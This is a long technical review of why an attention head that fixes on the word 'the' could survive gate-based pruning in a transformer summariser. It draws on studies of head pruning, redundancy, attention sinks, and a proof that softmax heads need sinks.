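The table compares the two rules for $\beta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the settings of an example in the paper by Louizos and colleagues.

| $\ln \alpha$ | Probability of being open in training | Final gate, 0-or-1 rule | Final gate, formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.22 |
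| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

A head with $\ln \alpha = -1$ counts as pruned under the first rule but keeps 22% of its strength under the second. Baan and colleagues count a head as pruned only if its gate is exactly zero, and they do not give the gate values of the heads that remain, so the head fixed on "the" could have survived at reduced strength. This is not very likely, because Voita and colleagues found that nearly all their gates ended up almost certainly open or almost certainly closed.

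We also don't know how much the head had to contribute to be kept. Baan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 for the sparse model, and in their formula the error is an average per token. Each open gate would then add 2 nats per token to the total, and the 21 that stayed open would add 42. Guessing at random among 50,000 words gives an error of only 10.8 nats, so closing every gate would have given a much lower total. Their program probably weighted the error and the gate penalty differently, so we can't work out the actual penalty per gate from the paper.

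### What lasted in the translation models

Voita and colleagues started from trained models with 48 encoder heads, added the gates and continued training. They kept the decoder fixed in this experiment so that it could not take over the functions of the encoder heads. When the model translated film subtitles from English to Russian, removing 44 of the 48 heads lowered its score by 0.25 BLEU. On a more complex collection of texts, removing 38 heads lowered the score by 0.15 BLEU.

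They had already given many of the heads one of three roles. Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads find a grammatically related word, such as a verb's object, clearly more often than a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation. The third role, attending to rare words, belongs to a single first-layer head. In the subtitle model, this head picked one of the two rarest words in 83% of sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most common.

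After pruning removed about two thirds of the heads, the remaining 17 still covered all of these roles. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are pruned last and that this confirms their importance.

The head fixed on "the" is specialised in that it concentrates on one word, but it has none of the three recognised roles. Its survival does not contradict the finding about heads with those roles, because they could all survive pruning along with a few heads that do nothing recognisable. The finding therefore gives no reason to assume that every surviving head has a useful specialisation.

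Voita and colleagues also measured the heads' importance without pruning. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's top-scoring word and divides the credit for it among the heads. In all four models they examined, the rare-word head received much more credit than any other head in the first layer, even though it scored low on another measure, the average of its largest attention weight. The same calculation would be a useful test of the head fixed on "the", but Baan and colleagues did not report one.

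### Two heads that can replace each other

A head can also survive because pruning removed another one like it. Suppose two heads supply the same thing and the model needs only one of them. The error is 2.00 with one or both heads and 2.05 with neither. Each open gate adds a penalty of 0.01, so the total is lowest when pruning keeps exactly one head.

| Open gates | Error | Price of the gates | Total |
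|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| First only | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| Second only | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| Neither | 2.05 | 0.00 | 2.05 |

In the original model, ablating either head alone has no effect, so both look useless. Pruning keeps one of them because the total is lowest with a single gate open. Ablating the remaining head then raises the error by 0.05, which makes that head look important.

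Chance decides which head that is. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two gates are open, and assume that an open gate is fully open. The expected total is

$$2.00 + 0.05\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2) + 0.01\,(p_1+p_2)$$

Raising $p_1$ changes this at a rate of $0.01 - 0.05(1-p_2)$, which is positive when $p_2$ is above 0.8 and negative when it is below. Training therefore closes the first gate if the second is open more than 80% of the time, and opens it if the second is open less often. If both start at 0.9, both fall towards 0.8. The random draws will leave one slightly higher, say at 0.81 with the other at 0.79. Training then raises the higher probability and lowers the other, so the random draws determine which gate stays open.

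Suppose two heads can do the same job, so that pruning can safely remove either one but not both. If one attends to "the" and the other to the previous token, we can learn little from the remaining head's attention pattern about why the model needs it.

Such redundancy may also help explain why some pruning methods work better than others. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) compared learned gates with the gradient scores of Michel and colleagues, both applied to already trained models. With 24 heads left in BERT, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another stayed above 70% with learned gates but fell below 50% with gradient scores. In a translation model with 24 heads left, BLEU was above 20 with the gates and about 0 with the gradient scores. In the example above, both heads could have gradient scores close to zero, so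 pruning by score might remove both, whereas gates that train together can adjust to each other.

### Six possible reasons for survival

Redundancy is only one reason the summariser's head could have survived pruning. The table lists six reasons, and more than one can apply at once.

| Reason | Would support it | Would count against it | Evidence from other heads or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head gives a small real gain | Error rises by more than the price of a gate when the head goes and the rest retrains | Error hardly changes after retraining | Indirect, from removing groups of heads |
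| The model needs a constant from it | Zero ablation does harm, mean ablation does not | Both do harm, or neither does | Yes, for large entries in language models |
| Pruning chose arbitrarily among equivalent heads | Repeated runs keep different heads and work equally well | A head fixed on "the" survives every run | Yes, in BERT |
| The head acquired its role during pruning | It attended to something else before | It was already fixed on "the" and did the same work | Yes, in translation |
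| The head matters for rare inputs | Removing it does harm on one kind of article | It does no harm on any kind | Yes, for a head in Llama-2-7B |
| Training set the gate badly | Closing the gate by hand and retraining lowers the total of error and penalty | The total rises | Indirect, from changing the penalty |

All six remain conjecture for the head fixed on "the", because Baan and colleagues report none of these tests on it.

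A small gain from a head would be easy to miss. The gates respond to the error in predicting each word of the summary, so pruning can keep a head that slightly reduces that error but makes no difference to ROUGE.

A head may plausibly survive pruning because it supplies a constant, but a head that supplied only a constant should be fairly easy to replace. Closing its gate removes the constant, as zero ablation would, but the model keeps training while the gate closes, and its feed-forward networks contain adjustable constants that could replace the lost one. However, models do not always make such replacements. When Sun and colleagues gave each head in GPT-2 an adjustable constant, the model still stored very large entries at particular tokens.

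Pruning can keep a head that matters only for rare inputs if the head helps enough on those inputs. If it lowers the error by 0.5 on 4% of articles and has no effect on the rest, it lowers the average error by 0.02, which is twice the penalty for a gate in the example above.

### Do the same heads survive every time?

If the choice among equivalent heads is arbitrary, repeated runs should keep different ones. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested this by training BERT five times on each of nine language tasks. The runs for a task differed in the random starting values of the layer that produces the final answer. After training, the researchers removed the heads and feed-forward blocks with the lowest gradient scores for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance.

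The heads that survived pruning in the five runs overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the runs scored between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task. Prasanna and colleagues say this is because most heads had low importance scores at each step and could have been pruned "with about equal success".

A head that is pruned in one run can still do useful work. Prasanna and colleagues built models mostly from the discarded parts, added a random sample of the surviving parts, and retrained the models on each task. These models averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, about the same as an older type of language model, which averaged 0.68.

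This pruning method used gradient scores, whereas the summariser's used gates that train along with the model. The five runs also shared the same pretrained BERT. Summarisers trained from scratch with different starting values have less in common, so the heads that survive pruning could vary even more.

There is some evidence that the most and least important heads stay the same. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) calculated gradient scores for BART-large, an encoder-decoder model, under different random seeds and learning rates. The scores varied, but some heads were consistently high or low within their layer. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) measured how much each head contributed to BERT's answers and found that the important heads were roughly the same across similar tasks. Both studies ranked heads by importance, while Prasanna and colleagues looked at which heads survived pruning.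 A few heads with clearly high scores could survive in every run, while the other survivors differ each time.

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, went further and removed heads at random before training the rest again. In a translation model with 144 heads, removing 60% lowered the BLEU score by at most 0.15. With half of the heads removed, the model scored 29.01 when they kept the heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found most important, and 29.35 when they removed exactly those heads.

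Voita and colleagues had used gates to prune another English-to-Russian model of the same size, and Budhraja and colleagues kept the same numbers of heads. The table compares the change in BLEU. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the remaining heads between the encoder and the decoder.

| Heads left, of 144 | Chosen by gates (Voita and colleagues) | Chosen at random (Budhraja and colleagues) |
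|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 to +0.04 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.61 to −0.31 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.14 to −1.05 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −2.14 to −1.26 |

Choosing heads at random worked as well as using the gates when about half of the heads were left, but worse when fewer were left. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models separately, but it suggests that some, but not all, of the heads the gates keep are hard to replace. Pruning left the summariser with 21 of 64 heads, about a third. At that level, several of the remaining heads could easily be ones that almost any other head could have replaced.

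### Interpretable patterns among the survivors

Prasanna and colleagues also examined the attention patterns of BERT heads that survived pruning, focusing on "super-survivors", the heads that survived all five runs for a task. They trained a small image classifier to sort these heads' attention maps by shape. A diagonal line means that tokens attend to neighbouring words, and vertical lines mean that all tokens attend to the same few places, usually separators and punctuation in BERT. The researchers put maps with no simple shape in a "heterogeneous" class and treated its size as the upper limit on how many heads might track grammar.

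Super-survivors were no more likely than other heads to have heterogeneous maps. The correlation was 0.015, or 0.025 when the maps also accounted for the lengths of the value vectors. But vertical lines were considerably more common among super-survivors than among all 144 heads.

A head fixed on "the" would also produce vertical lines, one at each "the", so it is less surprising that a head with this pattern survives pruning. In BERT, such heads may be needed for more than absorbing spare attention. For three of the tasks, the vertical lines remained prominent after Prasanna and colleagues accounted for the lengths of the value vectors, so those heads did take something from the tokens they fixed on. This result mostly concerns separators and punctuation, and the researchers could not explain why it held for only some tasks.

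This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues, who found that the heads left after pruning mostly had clear roles. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) conjectures that the two ways of pruning measure different kinds of importance. On this account, when one head is removed and the others stay fixed, the important heads often have no interpretable pattern, but when a penalty reduces the number of heads and all of them can adapt, the remaining heads tend to be interpretable.

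Even a clear attention pattern can be misleading. The same paper trained small transformers to copy sequences of brackets. One single-layer model copied them with more than 90% accuracy, although it seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The model could copy without attention because each token's representation passes straight through the layer. The head fixed on "the" is similar in that its attention pattern is easy to describe and has no apparent connection with the task. But the paper did not test whether the bracket model needed the output of its attention for something else.

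### Heads that change during pruning

Gate-based pruning changes the heads it keeps. When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder down to a few heads, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. They describe this as roles drifting to other heads.

To find which heads compensate for lost ones, Budhraja and colleagues removed heads from BERT, trained the remaining ones on a task, and measured how much each head's weights changed. No group of heads changed much more than the others. When they removed whole layers, the average change differed by less than 10% between any two remaining layers. The head fixed on "the" probably changed during pruning too, but these measurements don't show whether such changes alter what a head attends to.

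*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* argues that if the heads change too much in this kind of study, the survivors no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, so what we learn about a survivor may not be true of the head it came from. The summariser's surviving head may therefore have done something else before it fixed on "the", and sparsemax could have made the change hard to undo.

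To find out, researchers could save copies of the model during pruning and check when the head first fixes on "the" and how its gate changes over time. Li and colleagues similarly tracked which heads survived in BERT, using their own pruning method, which fixes the number of surviving heads in advance. The set of survivors stopped changing after 14,000 training steps, and training then only improved the remaining heads. If a head began to fix on "the" only after such a point, pruning would have kept it for some other reason.

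Heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with the same few heads that pruning had left, and these did worse than the pruned models. With 26 heads, the pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the new one 28.41. Behnke and Heafield, in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, also report that removing heads before training lowers quality, while removing up to three quarters of them early in training lowered it by only about 0.1 BLEU in translation from Turkish to English. So a head can be useful at one stage of training and unnecessary later, and pruning may not remove every head that is no longer needed.

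### Gates that settle badly

Training may also fail to find the best set of gates. If training found the best solution each time, raising $\lambda$ should never increase the number of open gates. But when Li and colleagues applied the gates of Voita and colleagues to BERT, the number of remaining heads often went up and down as they raised $\lambda$. No value of $\lambda$, however small, left more than 117 of the 144 heads. Between $\lambda$ values of 0.0009 and 0.0014, the number dropped from 30 to 11.

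Some of the heads in such a model must have survived pruning because of the course training took, since a slightly different penalty would have given a different result. Li and colleagues did not track individual heads, so we don't know how many did.

Their own method, in which the researcher chooses how many heads to keep, did about as well as these gates when pruning was light and better when fewer than a sixth of the heads were left. The summariser kept a third of its heads, which is within the range where the gates worked well. This makes a serious failure less likely, but one of the 21 heads could still have been kept by mistake without visibly affecting the summaries.

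### Survivors in more recent models

Recent studies have mostly examined the heads that survive pruning on narrow tasks, where it is easier to say what a head should do. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) pruned a language model on sentences in which it has to name the person who received something. Most of the surviving heads in layers 14 and 15 attended to the right name, and some of these directly promoted the right answer. Others attended to the name that occurs twice, including some that suppressed the wrong answer.

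These roles are much clearer than those of BERT's surviving heads. The task may explain part of the difference, because its answer is always one of two names. But the analysis measured attention only to those two names, at the point where the model gives its answer, so it would have revealed little about a surviving head fixed on "the".

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, learned gates for the heads of several Llama 3 models and used them to sort the heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that make no difference. They found that a model contains several small sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active, so a head may have no single role. This is good evidence that the redundancy in the example above also occurs in large language models, in groups of heads as well as pairs.

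Removing heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects on performance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed individual heads from language models that also process sound and video. Among heads that put similarly large shares of their weight on sinks, removing some improved performance and removing others harmed it. The paper concludes that attention to a sink does not by itself determine a head's importance, and that the value vectors at sinks may carry useful information. The paper studied sinks rather than function words, but the same caution applies to a head known only to attend to "the".

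Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads one at a time from four layers of Qwen and Llama models and tested them on 500 math problems. Many removals left accuracy unchanged or raised it. In one small Qwen model, removing a single head raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. Part of this gain is probably luck, since they tried many heads and reported the best one for each type of problem. Luck is a less likely explanation for the losses, since removing one particular head in the first layer cut accuracy to nearly zero in three of the four models. Nguyen and colleagues did not investigate what that head does.

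## Theory and small models: what a head does when it has nothing to add

The pruning experiments help explain why a head might survive, but not why it would attend to "the". According to Su and colleagues, a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks is that a head's attention weights have to sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. If this also holds for "the", the word receives weight only because the weight has to go somewhere.

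### Where spare attention can go

A head that should add nothing to a token can't set all its attention weights to zero. It can still produce a small output by spreading its weight over many tokens so that their value vectors cancel, or by concentrating it on a token whose value vector is short.

Averaging many value vectors can nearly cancel them. If 400 value vectors have length 6 and point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about $6/\sqrt{400} = 0.3$. With only ten tokens, the average has a length of about 1.9. But any component the vectors share survives the averaging, however long the text is. They probably do share one, since Ethayarajh found that representations in trained models point in broadly similar directions. If the head instead attends to a token with a short value vector, its output stays small in texts of any length, whatever the other tokens contain.

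With sparsemax, a head that has nothing to add still needs a token to put its weight on, because the weights sum to one, as they do with softmax. But sparsemax allows a cleaner no-op, because the head can put all its weight on that token and none on the rest.

### How well "the" fits

A good token for spare attention appears in nearly every text, is easy to recognise in any context, and can have a short value vector with little loss. In a model that attends only backwards, the first token meets all these conditions. It is always present, and because it can attend only to itself, its representation contains nothing about the rest of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in Llama-3-8B its value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as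 most queries, so it still gets a high score.

A news article almost certainly contains "the". If each word independently had a 5% chance of being "the", about one in a billion 400-word articles would lack it, compared with about 60% of ten-word sentences. In those sentences, a head that relied on "the" would have to put its attention weight elsewhere.

A head can easily recognise "the" in both cases. Every occurrence enters the first layer with the same word vector, so the head can pick them all out with a single direction in its queries. Later layers add information about the context to this vector, but the original remains part of the sum.

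In the first layer, a head can easily learn a short value vector for "the". Because $W_V$ reduces 512 numbers to 64, it maps at least 448 dimensions of its input to zero, and training only has to put the vector for "the" within those dimensions. The head can then no longer pass on the word "the" itself, but this does much less harm than losing a noun such as "minister".

This becomes harder in later layers, because the head also has to discard what each "the" has picked up from its context. It is easier in a short sentence with one "the", but the same matrix has to work for all texts.

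When a head has nothing to add, "the" is therefore a good target for its attention in long articles but a poor one in short sentences. The full stop is a strong alternative because it ends nearly every sentence. BERT's heads use separators and punctuation for this purpose, so "the" would be a more plausible target in a model whose input has no special tokens.

Some experiments by Gu and colleagues support the idea that a token's predictability matters. They trained small language models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the word vectors, and counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. When they put the same token second or third in every training text, the sink appeared at that token instead of the first. A sink can therefore depend on the token's identity, although this token also had a fixed position, which "the" does not.

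Gu and colleagues also gave trained models a text made of one repeated token. In Mistral-7B, the percentage of heads with a first-token sink fell from 97% on ordinary text to zero. They explain that all the copies have the same representation, so the attention spreads across them. A head's attention would spread across the occurrences of "the" in a text in a similar way.

### A proof for heads that wait for a trigger

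The argument so far shows only that a sink is a convenient solution. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax transformer must form a sink to solve one simple task. The task resembles the behaviour of heads in language models, such as the Llama-2 head that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia.

Each text begins with a start token and contains one trigger at a random later position. Every token has a marker showing whether it is the start, the trigger or an ordinary token. All tokens except the start also contain at least two random numbers, which serve as their content. The model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The model's error is measured as its largest error over all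 possible texts and positions.

The theorem for a single attention layer covers any tolerance $\epsilon$ and any small probability $\delta$. If the model's error is below some threshold $\eta$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\alpha_{i,1} \geq 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every token } i \text{ other than the trigger.}$$

A model that solves the task nearly perfectly must give nearly all its attention weight to the start token whenever it has nothing to output.

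The proof is by contradiction. Let $V = W_O W_V$, so that $Vx$ is what the head takes from token $x$. The start token can attend only to itself and has to output zero, so its own $Vx$ has length at most $\eta$. An ordinary token also has to output zero, and Ran-Milo shows that if it gives weight $\alpha$ to an ordinary token $x$, then

$$\alpha\,\lVert Vx \rVert \leq 4\eta$$

The proof of this bound rules out cancellation by reducing each case to a text of two or three tokens. The reduction works because adding tokens to a text can only lower the softmax weights of the tokens already there.

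Now suppose that tokens often give the start token clearly less than all their weight. Some ordinary token $x$ then receives at least a fixed weight $\gamma$, so $\lVert Vx \rVert$ is at most $4\eta/\gamma$, which is close to zero when the error is small. This bound must hold for a sizeable share of the random tokens, including two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in one content number and are otherwise identical.

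When $z$ and $z'$ are each placed directly before a trigger $t$, the correct outputs are $\frac{1}{2}(z + t)$ and $\frac{1}{2}(z' + t)$, which differ by $\frac{1}{2}(z - z')$. But the head takes almost nothing from either $z$ or $z'$, so both of its outputs are close to multiples of $Vt$. With at least two content numbers to choose from, we can make the difference between the correct outputs point well away from $Vt$. The head therefore can't get both right, which contradicts the assumption that its error is small.

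A head can't keep its output small by making the value vectors of ordinary tokens short, because it uses those vectors when the trigger appears. Keeping the output small the rest of the time requires a token whose content the head never uses, so that this token's value vector can be short.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer gives nearly all its weight to the start token at some position other than the trigger. Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers of four heads each, in which one head gave the start token almost no weight while others had clear sinks.

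The same task needs no sink if the weights do not have to sum to one. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and, in Ran-Milo's version, divides the rest by the number of tokens so far, not counting the start. The scores can be set to 1 when a trigger attends to any token except the start, and to 0 otherwise. The head then computes the exact average at the trigger, and all its weights are zero at other positions. Trained ReLU models also solved the task with almost no attention to the start token.

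Ran-Milo notes that the proof extends to any attention weights that sum to at least some positive constant and never rise when the text gains a token. Sparsemax meets both conditions, since an extra token can only raise its threshold or leave it unchanged. So the result should hold for sparsemax too, although Ran-Milo does not discuss it.

The theorem is about heads that sometimes contribute to the output. A head that never contributes could have an output matrix of zero, and it would not matter where it attended. Baan and colleagues describe their head as attending almost exclusively to "the", so if it does have a trigger, the trigger is rare. Whether a head ever contributes also matters for pruning, because a pruning gate has the same value for every text. The gate can't turn a head off at some tokens and leave it on at others, but it can turn off a head that never contributes, which lowers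 the penalty without changing the summaries. The need for somewhere to put spare weight could explain why a head attends to "the", but it makes it more puzzling that a head that never contributes would survive pruning.

### Silent sinks and sinks that write the same thing everywhere

The proof requires sinks to be silent. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, from June 2026, gives a bound on how silent the token itself must be. Suppose a head gives a token $s$ at least $1 - \epsilon$ of its weight, its output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

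$$\lVert v_s \rVert \leq \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

If the longest value vector has length 6, a head that gives a single token 96% of its weight can have an output of length 0.1 only if that token's value vector is no longer than about 0.35. If the token gets all the weight, the limit falls to 0.1, and the value vector must be exactly zero for the head to add nothing. For a head fixed on "the", the same reasoning limits the weighted average of the value vectors at the word's occurrences.

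To test whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained a single head on sequences of 32 random tokens. The head had to output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed dividing plane and reproduce the others, so a head that always output zero would fail. For tokens that required a zero output, the head learned to direct attention to a token whose value vector shrank almost to zero.

Further runs varied how often the head had to output zero, from 10% to 90% of tokens. Sinks formed fastest near 50%, but they also formed, more slowly, when the head rarely had to output zero. A sink still formed when the target was a damped copy of the token instead of zero, and stronger damping produced a stronger sink. This makes it more plausible that heads in real models, which rarely need to output exactly zero, form sinks for the same reason.

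A variant of the task shows that the head adds almost nothing when it attends to the sink because the sink's value vector is short. Tokens that needed no update placed 99.3% of their attention on the sink, compared with 1.2% for the other tokens. Setting the sink's value vector to zero left the mean squared error at about 0.019. Replacing it with the value vector of an ordinary token raised the error to 0.500, and diverting the attention to other tokens raised it to 0.144.

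The paper's other hypothesis is that a sink can broadcast. In that case the sink's value vector has a normal length, and the head adds the same vector to many tokens. The researchers trained a two-layer model on a task in which every token had to receive a transformed copy of one selected token, and the model learned to attend to that token from every position.

They found both kinds of sink in trained vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. Zeroing a silent sink's value vector changed little, but zeroing a broadcasting sink's value vector changed the final representations considerably. Replacing the broadcasting sink's value vector with its average, or with the one from another image, had a much smaller effect. In the heads they tested, the broadcast was therefore mostly the same across images.

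These experiments are evidence that all three explanations for the head fixed on "the" are possible, because trained heads with the same attention pattern can add nothing, supply a constant, or, at least in the small broadcasting model, pass on information that changes with the input. The experiments used images and random vectors, so they don't show which of the three is most common at function words.

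### Do sinks keep tokens from mixing too much?

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks help the model by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and after many layers the representations can become too alike to be useful. Sinks slow the process because attention weight that goes to a token with a short value vector adds little information from that token.

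Their argument uses an upper limit on how much a small change in one token can affect another token's final representation. They calculate this limit by multiplying the attention weights along each route information can take between the two tokens, then adding up the products. More layers and longer texts create more routes, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks.

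Their experiments mostly agree. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on pieces of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer pieces had many more, though prediction errors were similar across lengths. The sum-to-one constraint is the same at every length, so it does not predict this difference by itself. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the start token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. This is weaker evidence because the models may differ in more than size.

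In Gemma-7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how much this changed the other tokens' representations. The effect was much larger when they removed the start token. This fits their account, but removing the token may also disrupt the model in other ways. In one of their own small models, which was always trained with a start token, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

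The two explanations are compatible, because a no-op also prevents mixing. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma-7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the start token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest. The head writes little by default and a lot when its condition is met, much as in Ran-Milo's task.

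Too much mixing is a less likely explanation for the summariser, because its encoder has only four layers and its articles have at most 400 tokens. Even if mixing were a problem, removing the head would also reduce it, so this account does not explain why the head survived pruning either.

### Giving heads another outlet

If heads use sinks because their weights have to sum to one, sinks should disappear when researchers remove this constraint or give the heads another outlet for the weight. Gu and colleagues tried both in their small language models. The outlet was either a learned token before the text or a learned vector in each head. The table shows the share of heads with an average weight above 0.3 on the first token or on the outlet.

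| Attention | Sink on first token | Sink on added outlet | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Learned token placed before the text | 0.0% | 74.1% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value vector | 0.0% | 72.8% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value vector fixed at zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Learned value vector only | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights sum to one | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |
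| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to one | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |

The sigmoid rows are the clearest test of whether sinks depend on attention weights summing to one. A sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores. Gu and colleagues found sinks when they rescaled these weights to sum to one, but almost none without the rescaling. The result held in models with a billion parameters, where the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 45.1% with softmax to 2.5% with unrescaled sigmoid weights. Prediction error was slightly higher with the sigmoid, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

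Adding a key that contributed nothing to the output was enough to draw the sink away from the first token. These heads therefore needed somewhere to put their attention weight, but no information from that position. Nearly three quarters of the heads used the extra key, although only 18% had used the first token as a sink, so many heads seem to have had spare weight that the usual measure did not detect.

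Xiao and colleagues gave their model an outlet for unneeded attention, but it still needed its opening tokens, probably because the outlet's score was fixed. By contrast, each head here learned a key that could score highly whenever the head had nothing to add.

Gu and colleagues also varied the length of the outlet's fixed value vector. The share of heads that used the outlet fell from 73% at length 0 to 70% at length 1, 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20. At length 20, 26% of heads again had a sink on the first token. The prediction error hardly changed. Heads thus use an outlet less when attending to it adds more to their output, which suggests that "the" would attract spare weight only in heads where its value vector is short.

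A gate on a head's output is another way to let the head add nothing. Unlike a pruning gate, it depends on the attending token, so it can shut off the head's output at one token and let it through at the next, regardless of where the head attends. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with such gates had no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, from February 2026, shows that an ordinary sink already works like this kind of gate. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output equals a weighted average over the other tokens, multiplied by

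$$G_i = 1 - \alpha_{i,\text{sink}}$$

A head with 96% of its weight on a silent sink runs at 4% of its strength. When there are several sinks, such as each "the" in a text, the paper subtracts the weights on all of them, which is valid only if their value vectors are close to zero.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, using ordinary attention, a learned sink score with no value vector, or explicit gates. Averaged over ten tests, the models with a sink score or gates scored 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points higher than those with ordinary attention. So language models do not need to use a real token as a sink, although the gains are small.

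Even with an outlet, a few heads in each layer contributed most in all three designs while the others stayed weak, and this imbalance grew during training. In an ordinary model, the sink keeps an idle head's output small, but idle heads remain when the sink is gone.

Outlets don't always remove sinks, either. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink score, but the first token still receives substantial attention, according to the February paper. In the vision transformers of *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, gates reduced the number of silent sinks per image from 0.25 to 0.00 but increased the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. If a head kept attending to "the" after gaining an outlet, it could be because the head had begun to supply a constant.

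### From the first token to "the"

These results are strong evidence that the sum-to-one constraint produces sinks at the first token in language models. Nobody has shown that it also explains why a head in an encoder fixes on "the". Gu and colleagues leave sinks at words and punctuation to future work, noting that these vary between models and usually have no fixed position.

The first token also has less reason to become the sink in an encoder. When Gu and colleagues trained models that did not have to predict the first five tokens, the sink appeared at one of those five, but not always the first. In an encoder that reads a whole article, no token has to be predicted and every token can attend to every other, so position alone gives a head little reason to prefer one. That makes a sink that depends on the word more plausible, but it doesn't explain why the word would be "the".

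The amount of training text may also matter. Gu and colleagues varied it from 5 billion tokens down to 50 million and found that sinks disappeared when they trained on much less text. The summariser's training articles contain at most about 115 million tokens after cutting, near the lower end of that range.

Retraining the summariser with an extra key could partly settle why some heads fix on "the". Researchers could add a learned key with a zero value vector to every encoder head and train the model from several sets of starting values. If heads fixed on "the" appeared in the ordinary models but not in those with the extra key, the word was probably just a place to put spare attention weight. If they appeared in both, the heads would more likely be using information from the word.

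## Experiments on whether function words carry information

Retraining the summariser with an extra key could show whether its head gets any information from "the", but not whether there is useful information there to get. Several experiments suggest that models do store information about the surrounding text at function words.

### What models store at "the"

*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) measures how much function words reveal about a document's topic in two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa. At each layer, the study averages the representations of a document's function words and, separately, its content words, then infers the topic from each average. Content words predict the topic far better in the earliest layers, but function words become almost as informative as nouns in deeper layers.

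This is the best reason to think that the summariser's head could be useful. Suppose a head divides all its weight equally among the 20 occurrences of "the" in an article. Its output at every token is then

$$o = W_O W_V \left(\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j\,:\,\text{the}} x_j\right)$$

The part in brackets is an average of function-word representations, much like the one in the study. The head would add the same vector to every token in an article, and this vector would vary between articles. It could therefore give every token information about the article's topic, which might well help a summariser.

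The head could do this only above the first layer, and only if $W_V$ preserved the information about the topic. With just four encoder layers, the summariser's function words may hold less of this information. The study also averages over all function words, and "the" alone may be less informative than the average.

A second line of evidence comes from models that generate text. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tried to reconstruct the text before a token from that token's vectors alone. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to generate the earlier words from it. The score for token $i$ is

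$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

A lower score means that more of the earlier text can be recovered from the token. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores in every OPT, Phi and Llama model tested. Prepositions also scored low, while nouns were among the hardest tokens to recover earlier text from.

Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use these minor words to gather context. A simpler explanation is that these models predict the next word, and almost any noun or adjective can follow "the", so the model needs a lot of context to make a good guess. After a noun, the next token is often a comma or "of", which takes less context to predict. On this account, the information at "the" helps with the prediction made there, whether or not later tokens use it. The summariser's encoder does not predict the next word,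 so it lacks this reason to collect context at "the". However, function words in ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa carry information about the topic even though those models do not predict the next word either.

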